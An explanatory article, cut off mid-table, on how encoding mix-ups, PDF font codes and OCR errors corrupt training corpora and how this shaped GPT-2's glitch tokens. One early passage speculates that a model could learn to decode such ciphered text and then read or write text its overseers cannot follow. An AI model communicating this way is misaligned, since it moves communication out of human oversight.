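# Systematically corrupted text in web and PDF corpora, and what language models learn from it

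## How text gets damaged on its way into a training corpus

Developers first train a large language model to continue text from a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that software has gathered from web pages, PDF files and scanned books. Some of this text is damaged, and much of the damage is regular because a machine repeated the same mistake. For example, an accented letter becomes the same two wrong characters on page after page. A font's internal numbers replace the letters throughout a document. Scanning software confuses the same two letter shapes in book after book.

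Training rewards a model for finding patterns, so it could learn damage that follows a pattern. The damaged text might waste some of the training and leave the model slightly worse. The model might also learn to decode it, and could then perhaps take in or produce text that the people supervising it cannot follow. Which of these is plausible depends on exactly how the text was damaged, and finding that out requires tracing it from the author's keyboard to the model.

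### Characters, bytes and the wrong table

Suppose someone writes "The café on the first floor opened in 1801." The sentence consists of characters, which the Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms* defines as the smallest components of written language that carry meaning. Unicode, a standard that covers nearly all the world's scripts, gives each character a number called its code point. The code point of é is 233, usually written in hexadecimal as U+00E9.

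A computer stores text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and uses a table called a character encoding to turn characters into bytes and back. W3C, the web's standards body, compares the encoding to the key of a cipher in its primer *What is a character encoding, and why should I care?* Latin-1, an older encoding, has room for only 256 characters and stores é as the single byte 233. UTF-8 can represent every Unicode character. It uses one byte for unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation, and two to four bytes for everything else, including é, which it stores as 195 and 169.

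Text can be damaged when software decodes it with the wrong encoding. UTF-8 stores é as two bytes, 195 and 169. A program that expects Latin-1 reads them as two characters, Ã and ©, so "café" becomes "cafÃ©". The other letters survive because both encodings store them as the same bytes. ConceptNet's *Fixing common Unicode mistakes with Python after they've been made* (2016) attributes the mistake to software that doesn't account for other encodings, and reports that it turns every character outside the basic English set into two or three wrong ones. The result is usually called mojibake, from Japanese.

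*Fun with mismatched encodings*, a blog post, follows a dash through the same accident. The em dash has code point 8,212 and UTF-8 stores it as three bytes. Windows-1252, a close relative of Latin-1, turns those bytes into an â, a euro sign and a closing quotation mark. Anyone who knows which two tables the software confused can run the steps backwards and recover the dash. (If a site repeats the accident on text that is already damaged, the wrong characters multiply.)

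Other mix-ups are harder to undo. If the author's program had saved the sentence in Latin-1 and the reader's program had decoded it as UTF-8, the lone byte 233 would have been invalid, and the decoder would normally have substituted the replacement character, �, which is the same for any invalid byte. Confusing two one-byte encodings leaves even less evidence of the error. Byte 233 is é in Latin-1 and the Cyrillic щ in ISO 8859-5, so café can come out as "cafщ". ftfy, a program that repairs mojibake, doesn't try to fix most of these confusions because it is so difficult to detect which one occurred. The blog post also describes a bookseller's website where dashes appeared as astrological symbols. Its best explanation is that something had stored each dash as two bytes, hexadecimal 20 and 14, and then deleted every other byte. The remaining 14 could have come from any of 256 code points.

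On 31 August 2026, 99.0% of websites used UTF-8 and 0.8% used Latin-1, according to W3Techs' *Usage statistics of character encodings for websites* (2026). Text on the UTF-8 sites can still be corrupted, because Ã and © are legitimate characters, and a site that garbled its archive years ago can store the result today as valid UTF-8.

### Why extracting text from a PDF is guesswork

Our author might instead have published the sentence as a PDF. Adobe developed the format in the 1990s so that a document would look the same on every machine (Allison, 2022, *Brief Overview of the Portable Document Format (PDF)*), so a PDF page is a list of drawing instructions. *Chapter 4. Text*, from an O'Reilly programmer's handbook, gives a minimal example. `/F1 24 Tf` selects a font at size 24, `1 0 0 1 260 600 Tm` sets the position on the page, and `(Hello World)Tj` draws a series of glyphs, the shapes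 that a font holds for its characters. The codes in parentheses specify which glyphs to draw.

The codes in that example match the letters, but they don't have to. Allison saved the words "Hello World!" from Microsoft Word as a PDF and found an exclamation mark in the file where the page shows an H. The page prints correctly because the font inside the file draws an H for that code. To extract the letter, software must use a separate table, the ToUnicode map, which in this file translates hexadecimal 21, the exclamation mark, to hexadecimal 48, the letter H. Printing does not require the map. Wyatt (2022), in *Understanding UTF-8 in PDF 2.0*, describes the belief that PDF stores the text of a page as Unicode as a very common misunderstanding. The file records the result of typesetting, and recovering the characters reliably may depend on whether the program that made the PDF added the information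 needed to identify them.

When the map is missing, an extractor tries other tables in a set order and may be left with only the raw codes. Allison gives the example of a 2002 workshop paper that looks flawless on screen but that pdftotext, a common extraction tool, turned into useless strings. *Known Limitations and Problems*, from the extraction library Apache PDFBox, warns that users may get "G38G43G36G51G5" instead of words because the file holds only internal codes for its glyphs.

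What a model could learn from such codes depends a good deal on how much they vary between files. On the issue tracker of Apache Tika, another extraction tool, the developer Uwe Schindler explained that some programs embed only the glyphs a document uses and assign them whatever codes are available. Suppose a program numbers glyphs in order of first appearance, starting at the code for the exclamation mark. A document that opens with "Hello" then begins `!"##$`, and one that opens with "The" begins `!"#`, so `#` stands for l in the first file and e in the second. Programs that keep a font's original numbering can instead give the same letter the same code in many files.

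Even when an extractor gets every letter right, it still has to work out where words begin and what order they go in. Some programs write PDFs without spaces and only shift the position of the next word, so the extractor has to judge from the width of each gap whether it separates two words. Allison gives "helloworld" and "H ello world" as the two possible errors. Judging the gaps is hard because typesetting also shifts letters within words. O'Reilly's chapter shows AWAY drawn as four separate letters with a small adjustment after each of the first three. The file may also list the pieces of a page in any order. Extractors commonly sort them by position, which on a two-column page may join the first line on the left to the first line on the right. Footers also end up in the middle of paragraphs. Loskot (2021), in *pdfPapers*, adds that a word hyphenated at a line end can stay split permanently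 if a space replaces the hyphen, and that such cases are very hard to detect.

Bast and Korzen (2017), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Text Extraction from PDF*, ran 14 extraction tools on 12,098 scientific articles. Their own tool performed best but, by their account, was still not perfect. Typesetters often draw fi, fl or ffi as one joined glyph. In a plain-text copy of Bast and Korzen's paper, these have all become the replacement character, as in "di�cult", "scienti�c" and "brie�y". The same character also replaces the tt in "le�ers" and the Th in "�e".

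### Scans, and how to count their errors

A scanned page is a picture, with no character codes. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the picture into text, and many scanners then place that text invisibly over the image so that readers can search and select it. The PDF then has a text layer like any other, except that it contains any errors the OCR software made in recognizing the characters.

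The standard measure of the result is the character error rate. OCR-D, a project concerned mainly with historical prints, defines it as the smallest number of single-character corrections that turn the OCR output into the true text, divided by the length of the true text. Its example is the German word "ſind", printed with the old long s, which the software read as "fmd". Three corrections repair it:

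1. Replace f with ſ, giving "ſmd".
2. Insert the missing i, giving "ſimd".
3. Replace m with n, giving "ſind".

The true word has four characters, so the rate is 3/4, or 75%. A rate can exceed 100% if the output contains enough characters that were never on the page.

The error rate is a poor guide to how much harm an error does. If OCR reads the year in our sentence as 1807, one character in 43 is wrong, a rate of 2.3%, but the sentence is now false and nothing in it reveals the error. "fmd" has a far higher error rate, yet any German reader would notice it. Joined columns distort the measure in the opposite direction. The software may recognize every character correctly and still score badly, because the comparison follows the page's reading order.

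People who build corpora from PDFs must choose between what *AdaParse* (2025), a system for processing PDFs in bulk, describes as extraction and recognition. Extraction copies the text layer, which is fast but keeps any errors left by old OCR. Recognition ignores the layer and reads the text from the page image. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026), a Slovene project, received old OCR text with many of its scans from the national library, but the text was so poor that the developers redid the OCR. *Closing Cost-Quality Gap in Document VLMs* (2026) started with about 300,000 PDFs, mostly Russian, from the web archive Common Crawl. It compared their text layers with fresh OCR and discarded 60% of the material because the layer was malformed or came from low-quality OCR.

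Redoing the OCR on damaged scans can make the text much less garbled, but it can also introduce new errors. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, reports that text from a commercial OCR service had an average garbling score of 0.23, compared with 0.91 for the existing corpus text from the same scans. A second OCR model, run on 142,271 pages, sometimes failed to stop, and the team had to cut off the long runaway sequences it produced on worksheets. The paper also reports that none of the team's filtering rules can catch an error that turns one valid Tamil word into another.

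### Four kinds of damage

What a model can learn from damaged text depends more on whether the damage can be reversed, and whether the same repair works from one document to the next, than on what caused it. Damage can be sorted into four kinds by these two criteria.

| Kind of damage | On the page | In the corpus | What repair requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, one key shared by many documents | café | cafÃ© | Undoing the same wrong step everywhere |
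| Reversible, a different key in each document | Hello | `!"##$` | Working out that document's own table |
| Information destroyed | first floor | �rst �oor | A guess from context |
| Fluent text that was never on the page | "The café on the first floor" beside a column reading "collapsed during the storm" | The café on the first floor collapsed during the storm. | The original page |

The same kind of damage can fall into more than one category. Text extracted as font codes can be decoded with a single key if many files number their glyphs the same way; otherwise each file needs its own key. OCR that reads every long s as f destroys information because the output doesn't distinguish them from real f's, but a reader who knows the language can nearly always tell which letter the printer used.

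### What a model gains by learning each kind

Before a model receives text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single bytes from a fixed vocabulary. At each point in the corpus, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, which is one bit for a probability of one half and about ten bits for one in a thousand. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. The procedure doesn't mark any token as a mistake, so if Ã follows "caf" one time in ten, the model minimizes its penalty by giving Ã a probability of 10%.

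Training a model to predict text works well on damage that follows the same pattern across documents. Once a model has learned that © tends to follow Ã in damaged words, it makes less error in every other document with the same fault. The possible reduction is larger when a whole passage is in cipher. A model that gives all 26 letters equal probability has an error of log₂ 26, about 4.7 bits, per letter. Knowledge of English could remove much of that error if the model managed to apply it, but it might not. A model can also lower its error by learning which cipher letters tend to follow which, without connecting them to English words. Good prediction of ciphered text is therefore weak evidence that a model can decipher it.

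If the key changes from document to document, memorizing any one key helps little. The model has to work out the key from the passage itself, using letter frequencies and repeated words, and its predictions improve only after it has seen enough text to infer the key. There can also be far more keys to search, since shifting every letter of a 26-letter alphabet by the same number of places allows only 25 keys, while reassigning the letters arbitrarily allows about 4 × 10²⁶.

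When damage destroys information, a model can only fill the gap with what usually appears in that context. This is almost as good as having the original for "�rst �oor" ("first floor"), but nearly worthless for a lost digit in a date, unless the date appears again elsewhere.

A model learns fluent errors the same way it learns any other text. A single sentence in which the café collapses will probably have little effect in an enormous corpus. The risk is greater when later authors copy the error, because each copy raises the probability the model assigns to it, just as it would for a true statement.

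## Double-encoded web pages and the tokens they left in GPT-2's vocabulary

A web page that shows "cafÃ©" for "café" has been decoded incorrectly once. If software saves the damaged text as UTF-8 and repeats the mistake, Ã and © each become two characters, because UTF-8 stores each of them as two bytes. Programmers call the result doubly encoded UTF-8. In a mailing-list exchange, Duerst (2006) wrote that W3C's website had quite a lot of it, though usually only in single characters such as the copyright sign.

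A few pages on the Internet Archive seem to have been wrongly re-encoded so many times that a single apostrophe became almost 200,000 letters. Strings of those letters became entries in the vocabulary of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

### How one character becomes thousands

UTF-8 stores every character with a code point from 128 to 255 as two bytes. For code points up to 191, the first byte is 194 and the second is the code point itself. From 192 on, the first byte is 195 and the second is the code point minus 64, so é (233) becomes 195 and 169. When these bytes are misread as Latin-1, each becomes a separate character. The first becomes Â (194) or Ã (195), and the second becomes a character with a code point from 128 to 191. UTF-8 stores both of these characters as two bytes as well, so each time the text is saved as UTF-8 and misread again, their number doubles.

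Many of the new characters are invisible because Latin-1 reserves 128 to 159 for control characters, which browsers normally don't draw. The table starts from a single Ã, code point 195, and shows the control characters as numbers in angle brackets.

| Rounds | Characters | Full text | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | `Ã` | Ã |
| 1 | 2 | `Ã<131>` | Ã |
| 2 | 4 | `Ã<131>Â<131>` | ÃÂ |
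| 3 | 8 | `Ã<131>Â<131>Ã<130>Â<131>` | ÃÂÃÂ |
| 4 | 16 | `Ã<131>Â<131>Ã<130>Â<131>Ã<131>Â<130>Ã<130>Â<131>` | ÃÂÃÂÃÂÃÂ |

After *n* rounds there are 2ⁿ characters, half of them visible. The visible half alternates between Ã and Â, because a letter such as Ã or Â produces a new Ã, while the control character after it produces a new Â. Other starting characters give nearly the same pattern. The é of "café" becomes Ã©, then ÃÂ©, then ÃÂÃÂ©. The © stays visible because its code point, 169, is above those of the control characters.

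Windows-1252 behaves a little differently because it assigns printable characters to most bytes from 128 to 159. Datafix (2021) shows that three wrong decodings turn the letter ý into the eight characters ÃƒÆ’Ã‚Â½. A fourth would produce 18 characters instead of 16, since the curly quotation mark and the low comma in that string each take three bytes in UTF-8. Five bytes have no character in Windows-1252, and I18n QA's *Encoding Problem* lists Á, Í, Ï, Ð and Ý as letters that fail to convert for this reason. The runs in GPT-2's vocabulary contain only Ã and Â, with no ƒ or Æ, so the software that produced them probably used Latin-1.

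*A new class of glitch tokens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an Internet Archive page on which such a run continues for 200,000 characters. A single curly apostrophe could produce a run of that length. UTF-8 stores it as three bytes, so the first round gives three characters, and each of the next 17 rounds doubles the count, giving 3 × 2¹⁷, or 393,216. The visible characters are half of these plus a single ¢ that descends from the apostrophe's first byte, or 196,609 in total. The archive's page for a recording of *Ave Maria* has a run of exactly that many visible characters where an apostrophe belongs, with the ¢ a third of the way through. The cause of the 18 repetitions is unknown, but a program that re-saved the page's description after every edit could have produced them.

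### How the runs became single tokens

The simplest tokenizer gives each character its own number. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) does this for a file of Shakespeare and needs only 65 numbers. GPT-2 instead uses byte-pair encoding, which builds longer tokens by merging shorter ones. It starts from a small vocabulary, counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats (*LiteToken*, 2026). GPT-2's version starts from the 256 possible bytes and stops at 50,257 tokens.

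On a long run of ÃÂ, the merges go like this:

1. Bytes 195 and 131 merge into Ã, and bytes 195 and 130 merge into Â.
2. Ã and Â merge into ÃÂ.
3. The usual neighbour of ÃÂ is now another ÃÂ, so the two merge into ÃÂÃÂ.
4. The same step then produces tokens of 8, 16, 32 and 64 characters.

GPT-2's vocabulary contains this whole series. *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, an investigation into where GPT-2's strangest tokens came from, lists tokens of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 characters. *A new class of glitch tokens* adds token number 35496, which is 64 characters long. Each merge halves the number of tokens in a run, so the *Ave Maria* page would have gone from 98,304 copies of ÃÂ to 3,072 copies of the 64-character token. The series presumably ends there because other pairs in the sample were by then more common than two adjacent copies of that token.

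OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, so outsiders use a public recreation called OpenWebText. According to the post, it contains 9,468 copies of the 64-character string, all from archive.org. Three pages the size of the *Ave Maria* page would supply nearly all of them. Byte-pair encoding counts pairs regardless of how many documents they come from, so a handful of pages was enough to add several tokens to the vocabulary.

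The author also found no hidden characters in the runs, so something had deleted the control characters before the text reached the corpus. Two rounds turn É into `Ã<131>Â<137>` and Ã into `Ã<131>Â<131>`, which can each be decoded to the right letter. Deleting the control characters reduces both to ÃÂ, so the damage can't be reversed.

### Why a model may not learn its own tokens

A string can be common in the text developers use to build a vocabulary but, for several reasons, still give the model little to learn from in training.

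Byte-pair encoding keeps every intermediate token, even if a longer token later replaces it almost everywhere. GPT-2 has tokens for " practitioner" and " practitioners", but it also has one for " practition", which the LessWrong post found outside those two words only 13 times in OpenWebText, mostly in misspellings and words split by line breaks. *LiteToken* calls such leftovers intermediate merge residues and proposes removing them. The shorter ÃÂ tokens are likely to be leftovers too. In the *Ave Maria* run, the stretches before and after the ¢ both divide exactly into 64-character tokens, so the page doesn't use the shorter ones.

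Developers may also train the model on different text from that used to build its vocabulary, either because they filter the corpus afterward or because they borrow a vocabulary built for another corpus. Even when the text is the same, thousands of copies of a token may come from two or three documents. A model trained on the *Ave Maria* page could learn that the 64-character token usually follows itself, but hardly anything about what else might come before or after it. Which of these explanations fits GPT-2 best is unsettled. An early hypothesis was that OpenAI had excluded much of the relevant text from training, but *A new class of glitch tokens* considers this unlikely for most of the odd tokens.

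GPT-3 uses the same 50,257 tokens as GPT-2 (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*), so the effects on it were easy to observe. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* reports that one version of GPT-3 failed to repeat ÃÂ strings of every length from 2 to 32 characters. Two of its replies were "Hello, my name is Steve". A reader asked another version how a string of ÃÂ was related to TAMADRA, a mobile-game monster whose name is also a token, and the model answered about a row of question marks instead. These are informal tests on a few prompts, but they give no sign that GPT-3 had learned to decode the corrupted text.

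Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned this kind of anecdote into a systematic search for undertrained tokens. A model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers that training adjusts. In many models, the input vectors of tokens that never occur shrink towards zero, so a short vector is a warning sign. Some models use the same vectors for input and output, which rules out this test. Here Land and Bartolo took the average vector *u* of tokens known to be unused and measured how closely the vector *e* of every other token points in the same direction:

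distance = 1 − (*e* · *u*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*u*‖)

A small distance suggests that the token is undertrained. They then prompted the model to repeat each token in the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary, using prompts that work well for normal tokens. They counted a token as confirmed as undertrained if the model always gave it a probability below 1%.

The method was checked on OLMo v1.7, whose training data is public. The suspicion scores closely tracked how often each token occurred in that data. Testing only the 2% of eligible tokens with the highest scores confirmed 175, and testing all 49,575 raised the total to 191.

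Land and Bartolo confirmed undertrained tokens in every model they tested, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Models that share a vocabulary can nevertheless have very different numbers of them:

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed undertrained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 of 999 tested |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 10 of 993 |
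| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |

GPT-NeoX's developers used The Pile, a public corpus, both to build its vocabulary and to train the model. OLMo's developers reused that vocabulary but trained on other text. Land and Bartolo conclude that a mismatch between the text used to build a vocabulary and the text used to train the model is among the most important causes, along with the size of the vocabulary. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the models also differ in design and only GPT-2 XL needed the direction test.

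Land and Bartolo's examples from GPT-2 are mostly pieces of usernames and web-shop code, but several newer vocabularies preserve damage from text processing. Yi 9B has the tokens "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", perhaps because software mishandled the newline code, `\n`, and left its n stuck to the next word. Land and Bartolo traced a group of odd flag tokens in Cohere's Command R models to a conversion step in a Wikipedia parser. Llama 3 has "ЎыџNЎыџN", a mixture of Cyrillic letters and a Latin N that looks like mojibake, though they do not trace its origin. The makers of StarCoder2, a model for computer code, published the text behind its vocabulary, which let Land and Bartolo show that single documents had created tokens, including several from one file that repeated a long misspelled "Lorem ipsum" string. They suggest limiting how much any one document can add to the count for a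 merge, which would probably have kept the longest ÃÂ tokens out of GPT-2.

Later audits examined other faults. Merging bytes can produce a token that holds only part of a character, and *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (2024) lists 1,224 such tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,000 and 2,956 in Command R's 255,000. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, describes a search that prompted both models to repeat every token. They treated " Nameeee" as an emoji in some replies and as a mathematical expression in others.

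### How ftfy repairs mojibake, and when it should not

Ordinary mojibake is much easier to deal with, because the bytes are still there. ftfy, the repair program, reverses the wrong decoding. ConceptNet's *ftfy (fixes text for you) 4.0* uses the Spanish word "más", which turns into "mÃ¡s" after one mistake and "mÃƒÂ¡s" after two. The repair of the second form runs as follows:

1. Windows-1252 turns "mÃƒÂ¡s" back into the bytes 109, 195, 131, 194, 161 and 115.
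2. UTF-8 reads 195 and 131 as Ã, and 194 and 161 as ¡, which gives "mÃ¡s".
3. The same two steps on "mÃ¡s" give "más".
4. A third attempt fails. The á becomes byte 225, which in UTF-8 must begin a three-byte character, and the s after it cannot continue one. The word stays as it is.

UTF-8 has strict rules about which bytes may follow each other, so trying to reverse double encoding in correct text usually fails and leaves the text unchanged. But the reversal sometimes succeeds on correct text. Suppose a sign reads "CAFÉ…", with the ellipsis as a single character. In Windows-1252, É is byte 201 and the ellipsis is byte 133. Together they are valid UTF-8 for Ʌ, an upside-down V, so a program that reversed whatever it could would change the sign to "CAFɅ". A repair program has to leave this text alone even though its bytes are valid UTF-8.

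For this reason ftfy also judges whether the text looks wrong. ftfy's *Heuristics for detecting mojibake* describes a "badness" score that counts unlikely sequences of characters. Ã followed by ƒ, for example, is rarely intentional, whereas a capital É before an ellipsis is ordinary French. The documentation warns that longer strings, such as whole documents, are more likely to trigger a simpler yes-or-no version of the test.

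A narrower test detects the sequences that common UTF-8 characters produce when misdecoded, which allows ftfy to repair part of a string. An example in ftfy's *Fixing problems and getting explanations* is the shrugging face ¯\\\_(ツ)\_/¯, in which the Japanese character ツ has become ã and two invisible control characters. The bars at the ends of the arms are correct, but as single bytes they are invalid UTF-8, so undoing the misdecoding across the whole string would fail. ftfy restores the ツ and leaves the bars unchanged.

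That repair depends on the invisible characters. They are missing from the runs that gave GPT-2 its tokens, so each Ã turns back into byte 195 followed directly by byte 194, which is invalid UTF-8. Running ftfy over GPT-2's training text would therefore not have recovered the apostrophe.

ftfy also makes changes that have nothing to do with encoding. By default it straightens curly quotation marks and replaces full-width letters, which East Asian typography uses, with ordinary ones. Its author presented version 4.0 as changing less and fixing more. People who want to see what it did can ask for an explanation: alexwlchan, in *When fixing mojibake, use ftfy.fix_and_explain()*, shows the function on a title containing the garbled name "LeÃ³n".

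OpenAI used ftfy in 2018 to clean BooksCorpus, the collection of novels it trained the first GPT on. The pipeline for the PDF corpus FinePDFs also runs ftfy.

### Scandinavian text with the bytes missing

The National Library of Norway found damage that no such program could repair. It was training language models for the Nordic languages and wanted to add text from Common Crawl, starting with the 2013 crawl. *Character encoding errors in old dumps* (de la Rosa, 2021), a message to the project's mailing list, reported that the text was full of errors and that no encoding the team tried could fix them, because the original bytes were gone.

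The likely mechanism is the replacement character. If a Norwegian page used Latin-1, a program expecting UTF-8 would turn both "får" (gets) and "før" (before) into "f�r".

The library removed the documents with encoding errors and compared the amount of text before and after, having already removed near duplicates.

| Language | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 365 MB | 264 MB | 28% |
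| Norwegian | 3.6 GB | 2.9 GB | 19% |
| Danish | 3.8 GB | 3.1 GB | 18% |
| Swedish | 9.3 GB | 8.0 GB | 14% |

These are percentages of documents, so the share of damaged characters must have been far smaller. English would have lost much less because it has few accented letters.

Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl explained the cause in a reply. Common Crawl publishes each crawl both as raw web pages and as extracted text. Until November 2016, a bug disabled the step that detects a page's encoding before extraction, so pages that didn't use UTF-8 came out damaged. The raw pages still had their original bytes, so developers could extract the text again, but the loss was permanent for anyone who had only the extracted text. Nagel recommended starting with the newest crawls, where he expected significantly fewer errors.

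### How much mojibake there is

The library's figures are a rare measurement of the damage, but they cover a single early crawl with a known bug, and they count lost characters rather than reversible mojibake.

The evidence for large English corpora is less direct. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) reports the most common ten-token sequences in ten corpora. In C4, a cleaned selection of Common Crawl, ten question marks in a row occur 9 million times. Some software writes a question mark for each character it cannot represent, so part of that total may be lost text in other scripts. People also type rows of question marks for emphasis, and the count alone doesn't show how many came from each source.

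OpenWebText contains 9,468 copies of the 64-character ÃÂ run. At 128 bytes each, they take up about 1.2 megabytes, or 0.003% of a corpus that Elazar and colleagues put at 41.2 gigabytes. This share leaves out shorter runs and all ordinary mojibake.

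## PDF fonts that turn English into a shift cipher

Mojibake leaves most English letters intact, but some PDFs garble all of them. The page shows "The cat", while the extracted text reads "7KHFDW", with each lower-case letter replaced by the capital three places later in the alphabet. Julius Caesar used the same shift in his private letters, according to Suetonius. In these PDFs the shift is an accidental result of how many fonts number their letters. It can appear when a PDF lacks a working ToUnicode map, the table that links a font's codes to Unicode characters.

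### What an extractor does with an unknown code

Drawing a letter and identifying it are separate lookups, as Choudhary (2020), in *Error! The text copied from the PDF could not be pasted correctly*, explains. To identify the letter, software can follow an order of methods that the PDF standard sets out in a section called *Extraction of Text Content*:

1. If the font has a ToUnicode map, use it.
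2. If the font is a simple one, with one-byte codes, and uses a standard encoding or standard glyph names, find the name for the code (such as "dollar") and look it up in Adobe's list of names and Unicode characters.
3. If the font is a composite one, which can hold far more glyphs, and uses one of Adobe's Chinese, Japanese or Korean character sets, look the code up in Adobe's table for that set.

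Many composite fonts instead use an encoding called Identity-H, which passes each code through unchanged. In the standard's example of such a font, the codes are glyph IDs, which are numbers that identify the drawings inside the font. Without a ToUnicode map, there is no information about which characters they represent.

When every method fails, the standard lets the software choose any character, so the result depends on the tool. pdfminer.six prints the raw number, so a T with the code 55 becomes "(cid:55)", according to its *Frequently asked questions*. The extractor unpdf skips two-byte codes that are missing from the map, so whole paragraphs could disappear with nothing to mark the gap. Other tools produce the cipher by treating the raw code as if it were a Unicode code point. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) lists this method as the last resort.

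The same file can also yield different text at different times or on different machines. The bug report *pdftotext incorrect characters* describes a PDF made on macOS from which pdftotext began to extract control characters after an update. Allison adds that software often uses the computer's own fonts when it has trouble with an embedded one, so two machines may extract different text.

A wrong ToUnicode map can do more harm than a missing one because the map takes priority over the font's own encoding. Software that finds a map therefore need not try other ways of decoding the text.

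### Where the 29 comes from

A TrueType font, one of the most common types, is a numbered list of drawings. Number 0 is the shape that appears when a character is missing, and by convention the next two numbers are also special. In many fonts the space therefore has glyph ID 3. The rest of ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and punctuation marks, follows in the order of its code points. The code point of the space is 32, so for all of these characters

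glyph ID = code point − 29

Here is the calculation for "The cat":

| Character | T | h | e | space | c | a | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code point | 84 | 104 | 101 | 32 | 99 | 97 | 116 |
| Glyph ID | 55 | 75 | 72 | 3 | 70 | 68 | 87 |
| Glyph ID read as a character | 7 | K | H | (control) | F | D | W |

The shift is three places because ASCII puts each lower-case letter 32 positions after its capital, and subtracting 29 leaves it 3 positions after the capital. So a becomes D, b becomes E, and so on up to w, which becomes Z. The font's numbering then continues into punctuation instead of returning to A as Caesar's cipher would, so x, y and z become `[`, `\` and `]`. The capitals from A to L become symbols, those from M to V become the digits 0 to 9, and the last four become `:`, `;`, `<` and `=`.

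Digits, spaces, commas and full stops all land below 32, among the control characters, which are mostly invisible. A straight apostrophe becomes code 10, a line break, so "don't" comes out as GRQ on one line and W on the next. As long as the control characters survive, adding 29 to every code restores the text exactly. If a later cleaning step deletes them, "The café on the first floor opened in 1801." is reduced to

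`7KHFDIpRQWKHILUVWIORRURSHQHGLQ`

A person who knows English can put the word breaks back, but nobody can recover the year. The p stands for an é, which is number 112 in Apple's standard glyph order, the same number as the code point of p. The rule of adding 29 works only for ASCII characters, so applying it here gives 141, another control character, instead of é.

Developers have found the offset by comparing character codes with the letters on the page. In *The relationship between char_code in CharIterator and Unicode values*, a question to the makers of a PDF library, a programmer lists eleven codes next to the letters that should have appeared and concludes that they differ by 29. The offset is right, but two of the listed letters are wrong. The programmer gives K for code 38 and G for code 58. Adding 29 to those codes gives 67 and 87, which are C and W. The other nine letters fit, and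 the corrected list spells "Chad Werdon", the name the post gives for the file's creator.

*CMap from CIDFont with indentity-h encoding* (2017), a thread on Adobe's forum, describes a problem faced by a developer writing a PDF parser. In one French document, the codes for "FENETRES" (windows) were each 29 (hexadecimal 1D) below the correct ones, so the word came out as `)(1(75(6`. The digits of a tax number in the same file came out as control characters. The PDF's ToUnicode map was empty, and the embedded font had no character table of its own. Acrobat Reader's search couldn't find the words either. The developer saw that adding 29 would correct the codes but didn't want to build this into the parser, since this was one PDF among thousands.

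The same offset explains the "G38G43G36G51G5" in Apache PDFBox's documentation. Adding 29 to the first four numbers gives CHAP, presumably the start of "CHAPTER".

Not every font puts the space at 3. The standard's example font has it at 0, and a patent application discussed below describes a group of PDFs with an offset of 30. The offset determines how far the lower-case letters move:

| Code for the space | Offset | Shift of lower-case letters | "The cat", control character deleted |
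|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 | 3 places | 7KHFDW |
| 2 | 30 | 2 places | 6JGECV |
| 0 | 32 | none | 4HECAT |

All documents with the same offset share a key, so a model can learn the pattern once and reuse it, though this does not necessarily mean it can read the text.

### Fonts that give each document its own key

*CPR* (Kim, Park et al., 2026), a study of how to recover damaged PDFs for criminal investigations, compared the files that common programs produce. Microsoft's "Save as" and "Print to PDF" functions, and Adobe Acrobat on Windows, use the glyph IDs of the original font. In the study's example, "PDF" in Arial becomes the codes 51, 39 and 41, each 29 below the right code point. On macOS, the document editor may instead number characters in order of appearance, starting at 33, and Acrobat may do the same starting at 1. The numbering does no harm unless the map from codes to characters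 is lost. Then the same letter typed on two computers can end up encoded with a key that other files share in one PDF, and with a key specific to that document in the other.

PDFKit, a programming library that creates PDFs, used to number letters in order of first use as well. Lightrun's *Garbled text in Illustrator and Corel Draw*, a copy of a bug report, gives the result for "Hello Wörld!":

`!"##$%&'(#)*`

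The H comes first and gets code 33, the exclamation mark. The e gets 34, all three l's get 35, and the real exclamation mark at the end gets 42, an asterisk. Acrobat displayed the page correctly, but two drawing programs showed the raw codes.

The same corrupted string can stand for different phrases. Under this scheme, "The cat" and "My word" both become `!"#$%&'`, because each consists of seven different characters. A model could still predict some of the text without decoding any of it, since every character that appears for the first time takes the next unused code. At the start of each document, the codes mostly appear in order, interrupted when a character repeats.

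A reader who knows the language can nevertheless work out the key. *font cannot be extracted by pdfminer*, a question from the programming site Stack Overflow, quotes a report from which the software extracted the heading "Inspection report" and then almost nothing but codes. Here are the seven words that follow the heading, with each "(cid:4)" shortened to its number:

| Word | Codes |
|---|---|
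| 1 | 4 5 6 7 8 9 |
| 2 | 10 9 11 9 12 9 5 13 9 |
| 3 | 14 8 15 16 9 12 |
| 4 | 17 18 13 19 20 |
| 5 | 21 8 22 23 18 12 6 22 24 |
| 6 | 25 5 26 27 9 13 22 6 18 5 |
| 7 | 5 8 15 16 9 12 |

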